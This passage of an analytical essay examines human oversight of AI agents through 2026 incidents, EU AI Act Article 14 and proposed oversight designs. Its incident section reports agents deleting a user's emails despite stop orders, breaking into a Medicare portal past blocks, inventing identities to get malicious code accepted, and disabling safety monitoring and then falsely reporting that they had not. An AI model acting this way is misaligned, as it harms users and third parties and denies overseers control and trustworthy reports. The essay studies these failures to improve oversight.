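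This is reassuring about faults that people discover within three months, but less so about the rest, because someone usually has to notice a fault before removing it. Suppose 1,000 handwritten changes contain 40 faults and 1,000 agent-written changes contain 80. If people find and reverse 20 in each group, the reversal rates are identical, even though the agents' code still has three times as many faults.

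Permission records have a similar problem, because they do not show which approvals were mistakes. To estimate how many errors people miss, someone with enough time and expertise would have to recheck a random sample of the work users accepted, including work nobody complained about.

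## What incident reports show

Some failures of oversight are discovered because a monitor raises an alert, an outsider complains or the user sees the damage happen. Incident reports can trace what a single agent did from its instructions to the harm, including the moments when someone might have stepped in. Four incidents from 2026 happened in different settings: a private mailbox, a research task, a government security test and routine programming.

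### Four incidents

In February, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. By her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), she asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to, but it began deleting messages. Her chat record shows that she sent one question and three orders to stop between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. The agent carried on, and she had to run to the computer to stop it. It deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026).

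In June, OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or deleted anything.

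In July, the UK's AISI tested seven models on cybersecurity challenges in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 10 of those runs, in which agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organizations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented identities to persuade its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

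In October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents weakened its safety monitoring during ordinary coding work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one agent turned off automatic alerts to the security team while making a repair. Another removed a monitoring component while moving a program, then told the user that it had not.

| Incident | Record available | What revealed it | Time until discovery |
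|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox deletion | Commands shown in the chat on the user's phone | The user saw it | Minutes |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI's records of the run | OpenAI's later review of past runs | Up to 54 days |
| AISI tests | Transcripts of all the runs | An alert about unusual network traffic | Up to three days |
| Removed monitor | The changed code, and a false report from the agent | ABC News' account does not specify | OpenAI gives 6 October as the date of discovery |

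### Missing information and unread records

The removed monitor was a failure of visibility because a programmer who believed the agent's report would have thought the monitor was still running. The programmer could have found the discrepancy by checking the changed code, but only if they had a reason to look. Turning off the security alerts created a similar problem, since a security team that receives no alerts may assume that nothing is wrong.

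METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) catalogues 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case. OpenAI's October cases, which came later, weaken that reassurance. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the company had also seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off.

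In the AISI and Medicare cases, the information existed but nobody was looking at it. AISI later searched the transcripts of all 122 runs, but it had no monitor designed to watch the runs as they happened. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review that covered billions of runs. At one second per run, a person would need almost 32 years to get through a billion of them, so software had to do most of the searching.

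Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, was also slow to notice OpenAI's report of the Medicare breach. OpenAI sent the report to an email address for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at the agency saw it until a daily check almost 36 hours later.

### Too much power for the agent, too little for the user

Yue's agent had the power to delete her email, with only an instruction to stop it. The instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to condense the conversation to make room, and the instruction was lost. Yan cites the case to show that an instruction in ordinary language does not necessarily enforce a limit. If the agent's account had allowed it only to read messages, it could not have deleted any, even without the instruction.

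This was a failure of authority in a second sense, because Yue could not use her phone to stop the agent. She had the knowledge and the view of its actions that many reviewers lack. Her messages reached the chat while the agent was working but did not interrupt it. A product that offers remote control of an agent needs a stop command that the surrounding software carries out regardless of how the model responds.

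AISI gave its agents open internet access so that they could download tools, which also let them contact strangers. It had also turned off the model developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full ability. Willison (2026), commenting on AISI's technical paper, finds the result "entirely unsurprising" given those two choices. AISI acknowledges that it accepted the risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

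Both agents in OpenAI's October cases considered whether to keep the monitoring in place, then treated routine instructions as permission to weaken it. One had been told not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history, and it applied that instruction to security alerts during a later repair. OpenAI says the behavior may be "benign" over-persistence but that it does not yet have a satisfying explanation.

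### Discovering a problem too late

AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the affected machines within an hour of the alert on 28 July. But the unsanctioned behaviour had gone undetected since it began on 25 July, and the most serious sequence lasted about a day and a half.

The dates in the Medicare documents show where the time went:

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the breach on 19 June until OpenAI had documented it, by 12 August | Up to 54 |
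| From then until OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September | At least 29 |
| From the email until the prime minister's office learned of it | 9 |

Better monitoring could have shortened the first stage, but the other two depended on people passing on what they already knew. The Australian prime minister complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Earlier notice would have let Services Australia fix the vulnerability sooner, though it would not have undone the breach, which took place early one morning. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, so other intruders could probably have used it for most of the summer.

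Even a timely warning may not be enough when nobody can undo the action. An Australian user's assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The assistant could not reverse this, according to ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency. The harmed customer had no chance to see a plan or a prompt.

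### Why the maintainer's review worked

The open-source maintainer did what most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment failed to do. One difference is that the code came from a stranger, whereas people answering permission prompts usually chose the agent and have watched it do good work. Reviewing outside contributions was also the maintainer's job rather than an interruption to it. And doing nothing was safe, because the code could not enter the project until the maintainer accepted it.

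The maintainer may also have had outside help. A user publicly warned that the code contained malware, and a member of the public had examined it in an isolated environment. The agent denied the accusation and used a second invented identity to support its denial, so a reviewer counting endorsements would have seen two apparently independent people defending the code.

AISI credits human judgement and ordinary security practice with preventing the worst outcomes, but warns that in several cases they were only narrowly prevented. One maintainer's refusal does not show that others would have refused, particularly if the code had been better disguised.

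### Whether a stated plan would have helped

Yue had asked for the simplest form of inspectable intent, a list of proposed deletions to approve before the agent acted. The commands on her phone also showed accurately what the agent was about to do. One included a note that it would delete every message from before a certain date that wasn't on a list to keep. Neither her request for a plan nor the displayed commands protected her emails, but a planning stage enforced by software, like Claude Code's plan mode, probably would have.

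In the Medicare case, an opening plan would probably have looked harmless, because researching medical spending was a legitimate task. Websites then refused the agent access, and it reportedly bypassed repeated blocks, according to AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia*. A rule requiring the agent to stop or submit a new plan after a refusal would have let a person decide what to do before the agent bypassed the block.

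In some runs of AISI's test, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. If the agent had written this in a plan, a reviewer could have spotted the error and corrected the instructions. Reading a plan for all 122 runs, at three minutes each, would have taken about six hours. But the error does not fully explain the behaviour, since some agents went beyond the task even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

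The model's written reasoning revealed more. A summary in AISI's technical paper, which Willison reproduces, includes the agent's intention to make the second identity's support look independent. A monitor reading the reasoning during the run could have caught the deception without working out who controlled the accounts. This is good evidence that written reasoning can expose a harmful intention, but it comes from one case where the model happened to write the intention down.

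Plans could have been most useful in OpenAI's October cases. A programmer might well have rejected a plan that included the line "Remove the monitor to match the reference program", and a plan that listed assumptions could have included the belief that a ban on messages covered security alerts. But a less detailed plan might have included only "match the reference program", and a reviewer would have needed to know that the reference program had no monitor in order to catch the problem.

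### What a single case can establish

A well-documented incident can prove that a failure is possible and show how it happened. AISI's report shows that an agent can invent people to deceive a stranger without being told to, which someone designing a test might have doubted before July. It also shows which safeguards were absent and which one worked. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a 2025 framework, sorts causes into system-related, contextual and cognitive factors, the last of which includes misunderstanding a user's request. The condensed conversation in Yue's case is a system-related factor, while another agent's reading of a ban on messages as a ban on alerts looks cognitive. Both agents disregarded a safeguard, but the two faults need different repairs.

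Cases are much less useful for estimating how often agents fail. AISI's report is unusual in giving the total number of runs, and its figures imply that unsanctioned actions occurred in 9 of 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These are not rates for ordinary use, because AISI had removed safeguards and some tasks were faulty. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. AISI also cannot yet tell how far the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

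Incident reports also cannot show how many disasters review prevented. Suppose one company's agents attempt 100 dangerous actions and reviewers stop 95, while another's attempt five and reviewers stop none. Each company has five incidents to report. When a reviewer refuses a bad command, the refusal usually leaves one rejected prompt among thousands, and nobody writes about it. The maintainer's refusal became known only because AISI investigated the agent on the other side.

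### How disclosure shapes the record

Whether an incident becomes public depends partly on how the company classifies it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI treated this as a security breach and disclosed it the next day. OpenAI did not do the same for what became known as the wiki incident, in which its agents wrote to several internet sites. It regarded that incident as another example of misbehaviour it had already described in research. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* cites a Reuters report that the company had known about the problem for weeks. OpenAI responded that there was no clear standard for reporting such incidents and that it was time to define one.

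Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) describes six reports that OpenAI published in September under a new disclosure framework. Four more followed in October, including two on incidents that OpenAI rated "critical" but did not discover or disclose until months later, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A graph of incidents by publication date would therefore show a sharp rise in autumn, even if agents had behaved no worse than in spring. Companies that search their records and publish what they find will also look worse than companies that do neither.

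METR's catalogue has the same problem. Of its 24 incidents from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. That split reflects what the two companies published more than how their agents compare. Another 18 incidents came from METR's own tests, where staff picked the most interesting examples from more than 100 cheating solutions. METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

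Published accounts can also omit the cause of a failure. According to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), the agent "ignored her commands". This fits Yue's orders to stop, but she attributed the first deletion to the agent losing her instruction. A reader of the summary might look for a more obedient model, though it would be more useful to keep standing instructions outside the conversation or limit the agent's access.

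To distinguish such causes, investigators need the activity logs, the agent's reasoning and details of its tools, which companies often withhold because they are sensitive. Outsiders with access can fill some gaps in a company's own account. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published a 37-page report and METR and Redwood Research a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent investigations of serious misbehaviour to establish which models were involved, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active. AISI plans to have its own incident reviewed by METR.

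## What the law requires and how oversight could be reorganised

When a person approved an action that caused harm, whether they deserve blame depends on what they were supposed to check and whether they had a realistic chance of catching the problem. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires human oversight of some AI systems, provides part of the answer.

### What Article 14 requires

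Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine as areas where such systems are used. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the article now applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, as do the Act's logging duties.

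The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the system must enable overseers to do:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
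- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state

Article 26 separately requires the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to assign oversight to trained, competent people with enough authority to do the job.

The item on automation bias may achieve little. Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions do not prevent it, so a provider could add a warning without changing how anyone reviews. Much will depend on how regulators test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance* describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. Regulators can use a checklist to confirm that a stop button exists, but they would need an experiment to find out whether overseers press it in time.

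### Whether a person must review each action

Article 14 contains no general requirement to review each action. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and providers must enable the abilities the article lists "as appropriate and proportionate".

The rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd, supports this reading. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. If Article 14 already required a person to check every result, most of this rule would be unnecessary.

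*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) likewise concludes that the article requires a person to be able to override the system, not just be present. *Human oversight of AI systems*, from In Principle, describes oversight of a system's overall operation. If an AI system decides pay rises, for example, the overseer might check that the results stay within a set level of parity without examining each decision.

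Nobody can override a payment they learn about after the money has gone. Nannini and colleagues warn that later review may not be enough for irreversible actions. They also argue that a provider can demonstrate effective oversight only if its infrastructure assigns a level of oversight to every proposed action and records what the responsible person was told and decided. On that view, a person needs to review only some of the actions that the software sorts.

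This seems the most workable reading for agents, but it remains untested. The article does not yet apply, and Nannini and colleagues found that the EU's AI Office had published no specific guidance on agents by early 2026.

### The overseer as a "liability sponge"

Melanie Fink, a professor of European law who wrote a 2026 commentary on Article 14, warns that oversight can leave a person with responsibility but no real influence. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarizes her argument that civil servants may be formally accountable for decisions made with AI that they lack the time or understanding to change. Fink describes this as setting the human up for failure. Nannini and colleagues report her argument that such an overseer becomes a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they could not prevent.

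Harvard JOLT Digest uses a fatal 2018 crash in Arizona to illustrate the problem. A self-driving Uber vehicle misclassified a pedestrian, but legal and public discussion focused mostly on the safety driver, who was streaming a television show. The driver was inattentive, but Uber had also relied on someone to stay alert while the car did nearly all the driving.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the argument to a person who reviews 300 of an agent's proposals a day. In an eight-hour day without breaks, the reviewer has 96 seconds for each. The book treats this reviewer's approvals as evidence that the oversight design failed, and argues that accountability under data protection law stays with the organization. It adds that no court has yet divided responsibility between an agent's reviewer and its principal (the person or organization it acts for).

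A reviewer who has enough time, information and authority but approves an obvious fraud has still done the job badly. Planted errors can help show whether the reviewer or the working conditions are at fault. If most reviewers in the same conditions miss the same error, as 86% of Anthropic's testers did, disciplining one of them will not fix the problem.

Fink would keep people in the process but give them work they can do well. People are poor at double-checking an algorithm's accuracy, but they can listen to someone affected by a decision and make sure they get a fair procedure. Fink also warns organizations not to weaken other safeguards just because a person is in the loop.

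### Better conditions for reviewers

One response is to improve the reviewer's working conditions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate a task practise it less and gradually lose the skill to judge it. Their approvals may then make the agent worse. If developers train the agent on user approval, a tired reviewer who accepts any fluent explanation trains it to produce fluent explanations.

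Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to software and working practices. The software could prompt reviewers to record their own decision before they see the agent's, or to name the assumption behind an approval. It could also present related actions as one batch. Employers could plant errors and give reviewers who miss them a break or retraining. They could also rotate staff, have them regularly do the underlying work without AI, and avoid assigning reviews to anyone who benefits from approval. Passi and Singh add that employers should specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials or require it to repeat its work.

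There is still little evidence that reviewing agents erodes people's skills. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of automation and of people using AI for tasks such as writing essays, which do not measure how a year of reviewing agents affects someone's skills. They reject the suggestion that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorize.

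Time is a more serious difficulty, because a reviewer who first reaches an independent decision has to do much of the work the agent was supposed to save. When there are already more actions than minutes to review them, reviewing each one more carefully leaves more of them unchecked. Mitchell and colleagues respond that expert attention is scarce and should go to decisions that need judgement, while automated checks and limits on the agent handle others. That is reasonable, but it means that better working conditions are not enough without a good way to choose what reviewers see.

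### Limits set before the agent starts

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, would move much of the overseer's work to the period before the agent acts. The principal writes a "normative agenda" with four kinds of content:

- the purposes the agent should pursue, and which take priority
- the actions, tools and data it may use
- the values and commitments it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case
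- the conditions under which it must hand a decision to a person

Software then has to enforce the limits, for example by blocking access to a tool. An instruction alone may fail, as it did when Summer Yue's agent lost the order not to delete her email. After the agent has worked for a while, the principal inspects the records and revises the agenda.

Baum and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a slot that is already full. But over a week, most of the people it turns away are students, because they tend to ask at short notice. Someone approving one refusal at a time could easily miss this. A leader who inspects the whole week can see the pattern and add a rule that protects time for students.

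Critics can reply that people rarely know in advance what they will need to forbid. In Yan's experiment, participants who wrote rules blocked less overreach than those who approved each action. But Baum and colleagues do not expect the agenda to be complete, since inspection is meant to reveal what the principal left out. Yan's participants also had no chance to revise their rules after a day's experience. Revision still comes after the first mistake, however. That may be acceptable when an agent declines a meeting, which the leader can rearrange, but not when it publishes a confidential manuscript.

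Baum and colleagues acknowledge that agendas and inspection records can also become "oversight theatre", in which people complete the paperwork without controlling anything. Inspection takes regular time and attention, so an employer that treats it as optional will probably get only the paperwork.

They consider their approach compatible with Article 14 if people can still intervene when a trigger requires it. It is an open legal question whether a deployer that writes an agenda for a high-risk agent "substantially modifies" the system, which would make the deployer legally a provider, with a provider's duties.

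### Review matched to risk

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes a companion report on managing the risks of agents. The report assumes that people cannot approve every action in a long and complex task, so it recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Some actions need approval beforehand, while people can monitor others as they happen, review them in batches or use AI to help check them.

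A framework from Singapore's government, which the companion report cites, lists four triggers for approval: high stakes, irreversible effects, unusual behaviour and boundaries set by the user. OpenAI's browser agent Operator took a similar approach. It asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required the user to watch it work on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

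Under the Consensus's approach, an agent earns more autonomy by performing reliably. But an error-free sample is weak evidence about rare failures. If people check 1,000 random actions and find no errors, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day could still be making about three errors daily. Some serious errors will also look routine, so the sorting may not send them to a reviewer.

The companion report proposes that checks continue after approval requirements have been relaxed. Monitoring should run independently of the agent, and deployers should be able to intervene when the agent's behaviour drifts. If these checks reveal a recurring fault, the deployer can tighten the rules again. Like random sampling, however, the checks offer little protection against a single irreversible mistake. The Consensus also warns that people may struggle to verify oversight systems that run on AI, and lists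 ways to verify them among its research priorities.

### No more autonomy than people can review

The most restrictive proposal, which echoes Bainbridge's advice from 1983, is to let agents do only as much as people can oversee. Recent versions set conditions for deployment. Baum and colleagues argue that organizations should delay deploying high-risk agents if current technology cannot make them follow an agenda, leave records a person can inspect and incorporate revisions. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways the provider cannot trace. Neither group asks that a person read every action. A strict cap would go further and limit an agent to the number of actions its reviewers can check carefully.

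Such a cap gives up much of the benefit of using an agent, and it may not add much safety. People who see every action still approve many they should refuse. Delay can also do harm, for example when a supplier is waiting for money. A defender of the cap can answer that it obliges an organization to pay for more reviewers before it expands an agent's work. The organization could also restrict the cap to serious, irreversible actions. The proposal would then be close to review matched to risk, except that the software refuses the action when reviewers run out of time.

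### One agent and 1,000 supplier payments a day

Suppose a manufacturer's agent reads invoices, matches them to orders and pays 1,000 suppliers a day. A person needs three minutes to check a payment properly, and each reviewer can spend six hours a day checking. One reviewer can check 120 payments a day, so checking all 1,000 would take nine reviewers.

Article 14 would probably not apply, because Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that processes invoices and payments as high-risk only if it is involved in assessing creditworthiness. The manufacturer would have to choose its own form of oversight, perhaps along the lines of this table, in which the numbers are illustrative.

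| Proposal | What a person sees | What runs unseen | Who answers for an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better conditions for reviewers | All 1,000 payments, in batches by supplier, with planted errors; nine reviewers share the work | Nothing, while staffing lasts | The manufacturer for staffing and training, the software's builder for a usable display, and a reviewer for carelessness under fair conditions |
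| Limits set in advance | About 40 payments that hit a limit, and a monthly report on patterns | About 960 payments, within enforced limits | The finance director who set the limits, and the provider if its software failed to apply them |
| Review matched to risk | The 100 riskiest payments and 20 chosen at random | 880 payments, which a monitor checks | Unsettled, because developer, deployer and platform each control part of the system |
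| Autonomy capped at review capacity | All 120 payments the agent may make | Nothing; staff handle the other 880 without the agent | The manufacturer, and the reviewer for payments they had time to check |

Now suppose a fraudster poses as a real supplier and emails new bank details, and the agent prepares to send €9,000 to the new account. A reviewer who sees the payment may catch the fraud, but only if the display shows that the account has changed. A rule requiring a phone call before the first payment to any new account offers better protection, provided someone has written the rule and the software enforces it. Under review matched to risk, the result depends on whether the monitor flags the changed account or passes the payment because €9,000 is a routine amount. Under the cap, a person reviews every payment the agent makes, but staff handling the other 880 payments could fall for the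 same email.

With a different error, the monthly report on patterns is more likely to reveal the problem than checks of individual payments. Suppose the agent pays large suppliers first whenever cash is short, so small firms wait weeks for their money. Each payment is correct, so nine people could check them all without noticing the delays. The report's reader is more likely to notice them, despite seeing almost none of the individual payments.

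### Where the proposals part

**Writing good limits in advance** is easiest when software can check them. Software can check "Call before paying a new account" against the payment record, but not "Treat small suppliers fairly", because the right decision may depend on a dispute over one delivery. In one small trial at the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, an agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions but cost more to run with detailed ones. The laboratory's supervisor also worried that a very detailed prompt would "smuggle a solution" into the task, leaving the agent little to work out. Advance limits are better suited to payments, where many of the dangerous changes are easy to name, than to research and programming, where more has to be discovered during the work.

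Matching review to risk requires trusting monitors with routine decisions, which a strict cap does not allow. Mitchell and colleagues accept automated checks for properties that need no judgement, but only as a supplement to human review. Monitors have done much better at blocking dangerous commands than at finding questionable choices. For the payments agent, a monitor could therefore check whether an invoice matches an order and whether an account is new, while a person decides whether to pay for goods that arrived damaged. If the manufacturer can recover the money after a mistake, it could let the monitor clear more payments.

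The sharpest disagreement is over responsibility for unseen actions. Baum and colleagues argue that the principal must answer for a harm within their role, even if they did nothing wrong and could not have foreseen that particular event, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. They owe the people affected an explanation, and a good one can show that they do not deserve blame. If the provider's software also failed, the provider owes a full explanation too, but the provider's duty does not reduce the principal's.

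This account applies to a finance director who sets the limits, decides how many reviewers to hire and can stop the agent. The director can answer for how the other 960 payments are controlled despite seeing only 40 a day. The account does not apply to a junior reviewer who checks 120 payments and has no say over the rest. Fink's three conditions for effective oversight, which are the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment, help to distinguish the two roles.

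But an explanation does not return the supplier's €9,000, and Baum and colleagues leave open who should pay compensation. The law gives only partial answers. Spain's data protection authority has confirmed that an organization remains responsible for how its agent processes personal data, however autonomously the agent works. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have addressed the difficulty of proving claims involving AI, but the Commission withdrew it in February 2025 and has proposed no successor. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* expects contracts to settle, until late 2027, whether a promised human fallback is real. The manufacturer should therefore establish before the first payment what its contract obliges the agent's provider to cover, and when a reviewer's approval would shift the loss back to the manufacturer.
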